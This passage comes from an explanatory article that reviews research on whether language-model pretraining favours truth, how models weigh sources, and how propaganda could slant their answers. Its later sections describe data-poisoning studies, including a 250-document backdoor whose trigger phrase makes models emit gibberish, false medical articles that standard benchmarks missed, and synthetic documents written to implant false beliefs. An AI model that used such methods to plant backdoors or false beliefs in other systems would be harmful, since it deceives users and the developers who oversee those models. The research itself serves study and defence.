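Models of 86 million parameters are tiny by modern standards, so Krestnikov repeated the comparison in models with up to 3.08 billion, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. Half of the solutions in the training text were again correct, and he tested the models on problems that weren't in it. The table gives the correct solution's share of the probability, in per cent.

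| Wrong solutions in the corpus | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| One false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| Varied but predictable | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| None | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

As the models grew, the truth's advantage over random errors stayed at five to seven points, and the false rule stayed level with the truth. There is therefore no sign in this size range that larger models get better at rejecting a consistent falsehood.

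In the third row, the wrong answers varied from problem to problem but followed a pattern that a model could learn. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed error sizes was used. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits instead, which is harder to learn, the correct share rose to between 48% and 49%. When it depended on a calculation that the models never learned, the share returned to the level for random errors. Varying the errors therefore preserved accuracy only when the models couldn't predict them.

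The 474-million-parameter model still assigned 65% of the probability to the correct answer when the only alternative was the wrong answer that the pattern predicted, so the results don't establish that these models favored the predictable falsehoods. The low shares in the table may mean that the models had learned part of the false system, or only that they were less certain of the right answer. Krestnikov cannot tell which from the data he kept.

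There are other reasons for caution about the larger runs. Each model trained on less than half a corpus's worth of text, and each of these conditions had only two runs above 474 million parameters. Model design may also matter. An older design with 413 million parameters gave the correct solution only 51.2% of the time against random errors, barely more often than copying would.

### Swapping names in Wikipedia

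Most writing is less exact than mathematics, so Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with false details. He replaced names, dates, places and numbers with others of the same kind. In the consistent version, each item always had the same replacement, so France might become Peru in every article. In the random version, the replacement changed from one paragraph to the next.

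The models ranked the original paragraph above the consistently altered one in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth. They ranked it above the randomly altered one about 70% of the time. This isn't evidence of a preference, because a typical paragraph had eight items to replace and so many possible false versions that a model that merely copied the frequencies would rank the original first almost every time. Krestnikov therefore draws no conclusion from the random version. The consistent result is more reliable, though he could not properly control for paragraph length.

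### The explanation that failed

The preprint's title, *Truth as a Compression Artifact*, refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer presents as a finding. A model with limited capacity does better by storing a short rule than a long list of exceptions. The rules of algebra are short, whereas random errors follow no rule and take up a lot of space. One consistent false rule takes up about as little space as the true one, so compression favors neither. If this explanation were right, the truth should have a greater advantage as the false system becomes more complicated.

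He tested this by randomly assigning each problem one of up to ten false rules. On the pairwise test, the correct solution's success rose steadily with the number of rules, as the theory predicted. But its share against all possible false solutions fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten. Another experiment increased the amount of information that a false system had to store, and again the pairwise figures rose while the share against all false solutions stayed flat or fell. The apparent support for the theory had come from false answers splitting probability among themselves. He now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, and withdraws earlier claims that coherent errors beat the truth and that the advantage over random errors exists at every size.

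The second of these experiments also produced an exception to the main result. When the false system stored only a single constant, the correct solution received between 55.6% and 63.0% of the probability, depending on the size of the model, even though the false system was perfectly consistent. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will find a falsehood as probable as the correct answer. Krestnikov built this system differently from his other false rules and hasn't established why its results differed.

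Another of Krestnikov's results bears on Kevin Kelly's claim that true statements support each other while false ones clash with everything else. Krestnikov added checks that tied the result of one kind of problem to another, so that a false rule could conflict with the rest of the mathematics. The correct solution then won between 60.5% and 70.9% of pairs, up from about half. He measured this with just the pairwise test, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that a falsehood is at a disadvantage only when the model can compare it with something else.

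These results all come from one author's preprint, and almost all of them from formal problems with known answers. The models were far smaller than commercial chatbots, and none trained on political text. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The results are best read as a test of whether next-token training has a built-in tendency toward truth, and they suggest that any such tendency is weak and depends on the errors being unpredictable.

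### Crowds, misconceptions and false stories

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about scattered errors using different methods. *Transcendence* (2024) proved a simple case, in which a model learns from one source that is correct except for random slips. At a low enough temperature, the model outperforms its source, because the right answer remains the most likely one as long as the rate of slips is below 100%.

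Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by simulated experts in a fictional world. Each expert knew only some of the facts about this world and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, where it sampled from its probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The model had still learned the errors, but they were usually too scattered for any one of them to be more probable than the correct answer.

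Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share their misconceptions, so we can't assume that a majority vote will remove them. They found that a model could also be highly accurate if it was trained on the writing of enough simulated experts who kept largely to their own fields, even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts. This may help with chemistry or tax law, but it is less reassuring about politics, where people with strong views often write more than people with careful ones.

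Popular misconceptions produce consistent errors, since people who believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis all give the same wrong answer. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested language models on 817 questions in 38 categories. Most of the questions concern common false beliefs, which *HalluLens* (2025) notes appear frequently in training data. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to be less truthful, as one would expect if they were better at imitating what people write. But *TruthfulQA* didn't vary the models' training text, so it can't show that misconceptions in that text caused the false answers.

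That result is now mainly of historical interest. The models are five years old, and the test's questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. *HalluLens* describes the test as one of the most cited of its kind, often used in developers' own reports. Post-training can also teach a model to reject a familiar myth that is still in the corpus, and *Safetywashing* (2024) raises the question of whether truthfulness tests like this one merely track a model's general ability. A high score today would therefore be weak evidence that misconceptions cancel out during pretraining.

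A model could also resist falsehoods by detecting that a document is unreliable. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. The models quickly memorised the true answers. Much later in training, they developed an internal signal that separated true pairs from false ones, and after a false first statement they gave the memorised answer to the second a lower probability. In a separate test, the larger Llama 3 8B also gave the correct answer a lower probability when false sentences came before it.

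This signal distinguishes common answers from uncommon ones, and a common answer can be false. In these experiments, the true answer was defined as the one that appeared most often, and the false answers were spread evenly over the alternatives. If the same false claim had appeared in most documents on a subject, the model would have learned to treat it as true. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real-world false claims are not spread evenly.

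In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing consistent falsehoods in a large model and in ordinary prose. They invented 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, and wrote a detailed account of a world where each was true. They had another model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that fitted this account. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained as an assistant, on 40,000 such documents about one claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

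The model used most of the false claims when it wrote code or made estimates. It usually kept to them when a second model argued against them over four turns, and even when the prompt warned that it had just trained on something false. Slocum and colleagues also started with documents that were vague and sometimes contradicted the invented account, then improved one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent or more direct led the model to adopt the claim much more often, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

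Yet the most absurd claims were fragile. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify the error when asked to criticise a passage stating the law. A claim's plausibility to the model before training was a good predictor of how well the training worked. Like Krestnikov's cross-checks, this suggests that a consistent story is strong where little else in the corpus contradicts it and weaker where it conflicts with basic science. Political claims about recent or obscure events are closer to the first case.

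Slocum and colleagues gave each false claim a concentrated dose of text, with no documents arguing the other side. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, did mix the two. They gave Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, further training on texts about 52 well-established facts, some with the right answer and some with one fixed wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. With the wrong answer in 10% of the texts, the models gave it for 5% to 9% of questions. At 50%, they gave it for 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more the figure was above 55%. (The abstract gives the figure of 55% for mixes from 50% upwards, but the detailed results support it only from 90%.)

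With an equal mix, the models gave the false answer considerably less than half the time, unlike in Krestnikov's experiments. This is probably because they had already learned the right answers in pretraining. Churina and colleagues didn't test scattered wrong answers, so their experiment shows the effect of a repeated falsehood but not how much of that effect came from repeating the same wrong answer.

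### What this implies for ideological text

Coordinated messaging resembles Krestnikov's coherent case. If 50 outlets carry one government's account of a protest, their articles agree on who started the violence, how many people took part and what the protest meant. Nothing in the experiments suggests that training would discount this account for being false or one-sided. If the analogy holds, the model's answers should reflect the account roughly in proportion to its share of the text on that protest, unless it contradicts something else the model has learned well.

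Ordinary partisan argument is harder to classify as random error or consistent falsehood, because each side is fairly consistent but the sides contradict each other. Suppose ten bloggers who oppose immigration each give a different wrong figure for last year's arrivals. Because their errors are scattered, the model may well end up more likely to give the official figure than any one of theirs. But all ten also say the number is too high, and that shared claim doesn't cancel out. If ten bloggers on the other side say it is too low, the model has two consistent positions to learn, and the experiments give no reason to expect it to discard either.

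The analogy also fails for questions that have no correct answer, such as whether immigration is too high. Krestnikov's problems have a correct answer, so a 50% share means that the model has failed to favour it. On immigration, the only benchmark is how much text supports each side. Slocum and colleagues likewise tested factual claims, not values, and list this as a limitation.

Propaganda is not always consistent. A campaign that puts out ten incompatible explanations for a plane crash may confuse human readers, but in a training corpus those explanations would compete with one another, much as random errors do.

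## How models weigh a text by its style and source

The argument that sources average out also depends on models giving poor text less weight than good text. Next-token training has no built-in way to do this, since the corpus has no reliability labels and every token counts equally in the loss. But a model could still learn to recognise unreliable pages, because some features of a page predict whether its claims match the rest of the corpus.

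Suppose that on familiar subjects, pages in newspaper prose agree with most other text on 95% of their claims, and pages full of spelling mistakes agree on 60%. The model then trains on one page of each kind about a new event, and the two give different death tolls. If exactly one of them matches what other pages say, and their errors are independent, the odds that it is the newspaper page are 0.95 × 0.4 to 0.05 × 0.6, or a probability of about 93%. A model that has learned this pattern predicts the next page about the event better, so training reinforces the pattern. But the model has learned which pages agree with other pages, which is only sometimes the same as which pages are true.

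### Conflicting biographies

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models have such preferences. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two contradictory versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. Five passages in one style stated the first version, and five in another style stated the second. They trained Meta's LLaMA2-7B on all of them, then counted how often it gave the higher probability to the facts from a given style. A model with no preference would score 50%.

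Facts in newspaper style won 63.9% of the comparisons with facts in the style of a novel, and 60.7% of those with social media posts. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. Correctly spelled text beat badly spelled text 59.5% of the time. These averages hide a lot of variation, since newspapers beat novels on 80.1% of birth dates but on only 55.0% of employers. Two of the comparisons, repeated on other models, gave preferences in the same direction but of very different sizes:

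| Model | Newspaper over social media (%) | Good over poor spelling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B (English) | 60.7 | 59.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B (English) | 77.3 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B (Chinese) | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Baichuan-7B (Chinese) | 60.1 | 58.8 |

In the Pythia family, which comes in many sizes, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with the size of the model.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with sentences written like a novel, to check whether newspaper facts had won only because the original sentences read like news. Newspaper facts still beat facts from novels 64.8% of the time.

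The most important experiment tested where the preference comes from. Otherwise neutral passages about people each began with an invented newspaper name from one of two groups, A and B, which gave conflicting facts. For some of the people, extra passages with no named source supported group A's version nine times as often as group B's. For the rest, the training data contained only one passage from each group. The model came to favour group A's facts about these people too, although no extra passages supported them. When the extra passages supported both groups equally, the preference was close to zero. The model could learn the pattern even when the only clue to the group was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

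The same method also changed the models' preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when claims from both sources had equal support, and it reversed when the novels' claims had nine times as much. So formal prose has no fixed advantage. On this account, models favour it because formal text usually agrees with the majority in their pretraining data.

The evidence comes only from invented biographies and further training of finished models, and the team didn't rerun pretraining with different data to check the explanation. Style may also matter mostly when texts conflict, since realistic writing made comparatively little difference in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, which included no opposing documents.

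### Whether false claims cluster

A model could also judge a claim by the claims around it. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is probably more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. Ravfogel and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, and support it with data from a collection of documents with labelled events, 2.09% of which were "certain-false". Both events in a pair from the same document were certain-false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if such events were scattered at random.

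This measurement shows only that events that didn't happen cluster in encyclopaedia articles. The labels come from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators were told to judge each event from the text alone, without outside knowledge. "Certain-false" means that the text says an event did not happen, so an accurate article about a cancelled festival could contain several such events. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but they are Wikipedia pages, according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the collection. False claims may well cluster on the web too, but testing that needs a different measurement.

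If they do cluster, the benefit to a model is easy to calculate. In Ravfogel and colleagues' paired statements, both are true with probability *ρ*, and otherwise both answers are random picks from a large number *A* of possibilities. A model that knows which kind of pair it is reading predicts the second answer with an average loss of (1 − *ρ*) log *A*, because it is certain when the statements are true and has to guess when they are not. A model that can't tell has a higher loss, and for large *A* the difference is

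$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The saving is one bit per pair when half the pairs are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a one-layer model to start separating true pairs from false ones after about 7,500 batches of training. The separation also appeared with 99.9% true pairs, but later.

The mechanism compares each statement with what the model has memorised. When the model reads the subject, it retrieves the memorised answer, and when it reads the stated answer, it adds a signal of the opposite sign. If the two answers match, their signals largely cancel. A later step rescales what is left to a standard size, which makes the next prediction sharper after a match and flatter after a mismatch. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, and pushing the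 model's internal state in the "true" direction tended to raise that probability again.

The comparison works only on claims about things the model has already memorised. Surrounding a new, invented claim with familiar, accurate detail could therefore help it pass, though Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test that.

### Groups of authors

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed a precursor to the idea that models sort text by how truthful its author is. They suggested that truthful authors share recognisable features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model learns to represent the whole group as one "persona". The model can then write as a member of the group even on a subject that few members wrote about in its training data.

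"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" tested whether training a model on true answers to some questions makes it more truthful on others. It used Alpaca, an early assistant model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. After training on true answers to some of the questions, Alpaca answered 58% of the others truthfully, up from 32%, as judged by people. Training on false answers cut the figure to 7%. The training and test questions were factually unrelated, so the model can't have learned the new answers from the training examples. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help. Part of the gain may come from the model learning to say "no", which is often the right reply because many of the questions contain a false assumption.

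A second experiment used arithmetic to control what each simulated author wrote. Each operation symbol had a true meaning and a false one. For example, a symbol might truly mean addition, but some authors used it for subtraction. When some authors were right about every operation and others about none, a small model generalized a new author's reliability to an operation it had never seen that author use. When each author was right about some operations and wrong about others, the model couldn't do this consistently. It predicted false answers from even the most reliable new author, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operation. Many partisan outlets resemble this second case because they report sports results accurately but slant their political coverage.

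Joshi and colleagues also found that the model computed both the true and the false answer internally, whichever author it was imitating. They could read the true answer from its internal state at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, far above the rates for an unrelated answer. If large models work similarly, a discounted claim remains in the weights, and a prompt that resembles its source may lead the model to repeat it. The study leaves open whether the features that mark truthful authors are related to truth or merely superficial.

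### Labelling the source

In the cases discussed so far, the model had to infer the source from the text. In several experiments, researchers instead give the model a source label, so they can change the label without changing the text.

For *Physics of Language Models*, part of a series of controlled experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text described a limited set of people, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk: biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge that the model stored by a factor of up to 20, compared with the same training without junk. Putting one special token before every useful biography reduced the drop to a factor of two. Nobody told the model what the token meant, so it evidently learned during training that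 the text after it was worth memorising.

Repetition made this text worth memorising. All the biographies were invented, so the junk ones were no less accurate than the useful ones, but their facts almost never came up again. Junk that repeated the facts of just 1,000 people did not impair the model's storage of useful knowledge. The experiment therefore supports the view that models learn little from junk that appears only once, but it gives no reason to expect the same of propaganda that hundreds of sites repeat.

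In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that a source's record of reliability affected how much a model learned from it. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and added short definitions saying which alias stood for whom. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, which stood in for sources. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted a set of questions and answers in the same training data, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a reliable definition said "xyz" was Cleopatra, xyz was a queen in the answers. The team then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, without any questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag.

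The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. It is also hard to explain why the model, when asked directly whom an alias stood for, did better with definitions that had a tag it had never seen before than with those that had the reliable tag. This difference disappeared when all the training took place in one stage.

In another version of the experiment, the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one was wrong 95% of the time. The model learned the reliable tag's false definitions better than the unreliable tag's true ones. A source's good record thus made the model more likely to learn its errors, even though other training data contradicted them.

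Developers have started to label sources in real pretraining, though mainly to make it more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model could also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters needed a third less data to reach the same average test score than it did without the labels. Adding a domain to a question also affected the trained model's answers. The model got 60.9% of common-sense questions right when they followed the address of a trivia site, compared with 53.6% when they followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Tests with meaningless codes in place of the addresses showed that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source.

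Later studies disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topics did not, whereas *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores work about as well as addresses if they are fine-grained enough. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels improve performance on long prompts but not on short ones. This may matter for politics, where a user's question is often a single line. At least one large released model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), was trained with the content type, language, domain and source in front of each example.

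None of these four studies of labelling in pretraining tested whether a model gives less weight to claims from a disreputable source. The closest to political text is *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), which trained models on English-language news with and without labels giving the web address, country and continent. It then tested them on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. When the prompt named the country, the three-billion-parameter model trained with labels shifted towards the locally correct answer for both countries in a pair 24.1% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the model trained without them. The labels therefore helped slightly to keep different countries' facts separate, but this result doesn't show whether they would also keep different governments' slants separate.

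### Spam and well-written propaganda

Models probably discount crude political spam somewhat even when it passes the quality filters, because it is often badly spelled and contradicts familiar facts. But this is an inference from invented biographies and simple factual statements. The discount may also be modest, since the badly spelled facts in Li and colleagues' experiment still won about 40% of the comparisons.

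Propaganda written as ordinary news resembles a trusted source. A state news agency uses formal prose and correct spelling, and most of its statements about dates, job titles and football results match other reports. If Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result carries over, that record would give the agency's false or slanted claims more influence on the model. This is also an inference, because none of the experiments in this section trained a model on partisan text and then measured its stance. Moreover, a source can't build a record of accuracy on questions of values, because they have no correct answers.

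The size of the effect would depend on how strongly the model weights the source. If each of its documents counts *v* times as much as another document on the same topic, a share *w* of the text becomes an effective share of

$$w'=\frac{vw}{vw+1-w}$$

If spam makes up 10% of the text on a topic and counts half as much as other text, its effective share is 5.3%. If a news agency supplies 80% of the text and counts double, its effective share is 89%.

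The second case is realistic if models learn to treat agreement with the majority as a sign of reliability. Where government-scripted news supplies most of the text on a subject in some language, the official outlets agree with one another and an independent newspaper is the outlier. A model that gives less weight to outliers would give less weight to the independent newspaper.

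## How much text it takes

How small a source is depends on what we measure it against. The second premise of the averaging argument, that any one source is too small to matter, is about the source's share of the whole corpus. Suppose a state newspaper contributes 250 articles of 1,000 tokens each about the Velda Dam. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, which has 5.9 trillion tokens, they make up about 0.000004% of the text. The number of documents is 250, however large the corpus is. The newspaper's share of the text about the dam depends on how much others wrote about it. If the corpus has only 50 other articles on the dam, all of the same length, that share is 83%. If the newspaper had instead written 250 articles about inflation, and the corpus had a million others on the subject, its share would be 0.025%.

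Experiments on data poisoning, in which someone deliberately places text in training data to change a model's behavior, show that the first of these numbers can be a poor guide to a source's influence. People who call a source negligible usually have that number in mind.

### A fixed number of documents

In earlier studies of poisoning, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage soon becomes an unrealistic amount of writing. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

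They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Of these, 36 received about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other 36, all in the two smallest sizes, received either half or double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points. These documents taught the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase is in the prompt. In these models, the phrase triggered gibberish in place of normal text.

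The team measured success by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. For 300 test passages, they compared the perplexity of the model's continuation with and without the phrase. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

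The effect was similar across model sizes, though not identical. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the results were much closer across sizes. The output of the two largest models also began to break down sooner, after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, compared with 150 to 250 for the smallest model. This fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion that extra clean text may dilute the poison, but larger models learn from fewer examples.

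They found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They took a model with 6.9 billion parameters from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it with poisoned text at rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had seen, and very little on the rate. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

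Both behaviours are simple and easy to measure, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold in larger models. Another reason for caution is that 20 tokens per parameter is little by current standards. Olmo 3's corpus has well over 100 tokens per parameter for its 32-billion-parameter model, while no model in the poisoning study received more than about 40.

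### Why a backdoor meets no opposition

The mixture formula explains why clean text gave so little protection. For a prompt that contains the backdoor phrase, the relevant part of the corpus is the text that follows that phrase, and all of it is poisoned. The poisoned share within the topic stays at 100% however much clean text is added, even twenty times as much, because none of the clean text contains the phrase.

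A political claim usually competes with other documents on the same subject. Suppose that 250 articles strongly favour a tax reform, with a stance score of 1, and that 5,000 other articles on the reform have an average score of −0.2. By the formula for skew, the 250 articles move the average answer by 0.057 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the corpus grows twentyfold, so that it has 100,000 other articles but the same 250 in favour, the skew falls to 0.003. The number of documents needed for a given effect therefore grows with the number of rival documents, and the figure of 250 can't be applied to subjects like this.

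However, many subjects resemble the backdoor phrase more than they resemble tax reform. Few people may have written about a provincial official, a border dispute between two small countries, or even a well-known event in a language with few web pages. A larger crawl won't help if no one has written competing articles. If one government's media wrote most of the text about an official, the official's name works much like a backdoor phrase, except that ordinary users have reasons to type it.

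The reply assumes that the model learns from the few documents that exist. A backdoor is a single rule repeated in every poisoned document, but an obscure subject may consist of many claims that each appear only a few times. The experiments on thresholds below suggest that a model may learn none of these claims from any source.

### Medical misinformation in a pretraining corpus

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested false medical articles that contained no trigger phrase. They used a language model to write the articles, added them to the Pile, a widely used training corpus, and examined how often the resulting models gave harmful answers. TechSpot reports that they began with 0.5% and 1% false text in one of three areas of medicine, then lowered the percentage to find the point where the harm stopped.

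At the lowest dose in one study, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers at that dose contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, notes that the prompts behind the 4.8% figure were adversarial, so an ordinary patient's question might produce harmful answers less often.

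Vaccines, unlike a backdoor phrase, are covered by plenty of competing text, since the Pile includes a large collection of medical research. The study is therefore better evidence against the premise than the backdoor experiments. However, the effect was small, and the mixture formula could explain it. The false articles made up 1% of the text about vaccines if the corpus had 100 million tokens on the topic, and 5% if it had only 20 million. In either case, a few per cent more harmful answers would be unsurprising, even though the false text was one part in 100,000 of the whole corpus.

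We can't tell from this result whether the articles' share of the corpus or their number mattered. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the same effect would require about 118,000 articles of the same length if the share matters, but still only 2,000 if the number does. The higher figure seems more likely for vaccines, because a larger corpus would also contain more accurate text about them.

The most popular open-source benchmarks didn't detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the researchers work. That is understandable, because a benchmark covering many subjects has few questions on any one of them, and a model can answer those correctly while giving bad advice elsewhere.

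A newer experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), supports this with a closer comparison. They further trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on text that included false statements about capital cities, and its accuracy on a benchmark of 14,042 questions fell by 4.39 percentage points. A copy trained on true statements in the same positions lost almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference was within the range of chance. A developer would have seen a general decline from further training, with no sign that the text was false.

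### Changing the dose of a false claim

The medical study varied the amount of false text in a large corpus, while Churina and colleagues varied the share of text on a topic that was false, which is closer to what the mixture formula describes. Their further training used only texts about the facts they tested, so when 10% of those texts were false, 10% of what the model read on the subject at that stage was false. As described earlier, the models preferred the false answers more often as this share rose.

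During training, a model's preferences stayed about the same for a long time and then switched quickly. When all the texts were false, the first visible shift came after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The proportion of unclear answers stayed fairly steady as the dose rose, so most of the drop in correct answers was matched by a rise in false ones.

Concrete facts that come up often also shifted further than specialised or dated ones, even though the models had the same exposure to false text about each. This seems to conflict with the idea that obscure subjects are the easiest to distort, but it doesn't refute it, because the obscure facts in the experiment had as much true text beside the false text as the familiar ones did. It suggests that if obscure subjects are vulnerable, the reason is a lack of true text to counter the false text, rather than obscurity itself.

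Tian and Rizoiu counted false statements instead of measuring their share of the training data. They added false sentences, such as one naming Berlin as the capital of France, and none defending the true answer. With 500 false statements about each country, two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000, eight models of various sizes preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time on average.

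The models had begun to shift well before the apparent threshold between 500 and 1,000 statements. In the cases where the smallest model still ranked the true capital higher after 500 false statements, the true capital's lead in log probability per token had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15. A test that records only which answer the model ranks higher would show no effect in these cases, even though the model was close to switching. Some of the sudden switches that Churina and colleagues observed may have built up in the same way.

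The required dose also depends on how the model has to use the claim. Tian and Rizoiu had their models answer yes-or-no questions in a guessing game, such as whether a country's capital was among four listed cities. A fixed rule then used seven answers to pick one of eight cities. At 1,000 statements per country, the false capital was almost always the preferred answer to a direct question. In the game, however, the rule picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements. This is partly because the rule can correct a single wrong answer, but in the smallest model, most individual answers also failed to follow the false fact. A dose that changes a model's direct answers may therefore not change most of what it does with the information.

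### A slanted story about bushfires

Capital cities are a poor model for politics, so Tian and Rizoiu also used real posts about a politically contested event. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people over fires and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists, which supported a story that blamed arsonists for the disaster.

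The researchers gave a Qwen model further training on 256,000 tokens, of which 1.76% came from 100 passages based on the posts. They trained other copies with corrected versions of the posts or neutral text in the same places. They then asked each model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None of the 12 prompts contained the claim, and ten didn't mention arson.

| Text in the 100 passages | Answers asserting arson arrests |
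|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

This is a slanted default answer in the sense used here, because users who asked a general question got the arson story without asking for it. The effect was strongest in public briefings, where seven of nine answers included the story. The average of 42% is imprecise because the effect varied between training runs, from two of 12 answers to eight of 12.

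In a further test, the researchers separately varied the wording of the posts and the number of arrests they gave. Training on posts that mentioned arson arrests led the model to output claims of arson arrests, even when the posts gave the accurate figure of 24. Models trained on the original posts also often repeated the story without the inflated number. The slant came from the wording, so correcting only the number would not have removed it.

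The 100 passages totaled only roughly 4,500 tokens, but they made up nearly 2% of the text at the end of training, and presumably almost everything about the bushfires that the model was trained on at that stage. The same passages would probably have much less effect in a corpus of trillions of tokens that also included thousands of news reports about the fires. The closest political counterpart is the experiment with Chinese state-coordinated news, in which 6,400 scripted documents had an effect.

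### When a claim is too rare to learn

A source can also make up too little of the training data for a model to learn anything from it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and educational web pages. Each biography contained five facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested whether the models could complete a sentence with the right fact.

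A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the training text or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, went from near zero at a share of 30% to about 80% at a share of 40%. These shares are so high because the models were small and had very many facts to store, so they are a poor guide to the share that a newspaper would need. The important result is the sudden jump, which Gu and colleagues also found in the loss. Because the loss can change gradually, the jump isn't merely an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong.

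More training didn't get the models over the threshold. At a share of 20%, the team kept training the smaller model until it had processed each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still close to zero.

They explain this by treating the model as a store with limited space, which training fills with whatever reduces the average loss most. Suppose that a fact comes up with frequency *f* in the corpus. Storing one more bit of information about it lowers the loss by about *f*. The same space could hold something about the rest of the web instead. If a model with capacity *M* has a loss of *C* + *AM*<sup>−*α*</sup> on web text, one more unit of capacity lowers that loss by about *αAM*<sup>−(*α*+1)</sup>. The fact is worth storing only if *f* is larger than this, so the threshold frequency follows

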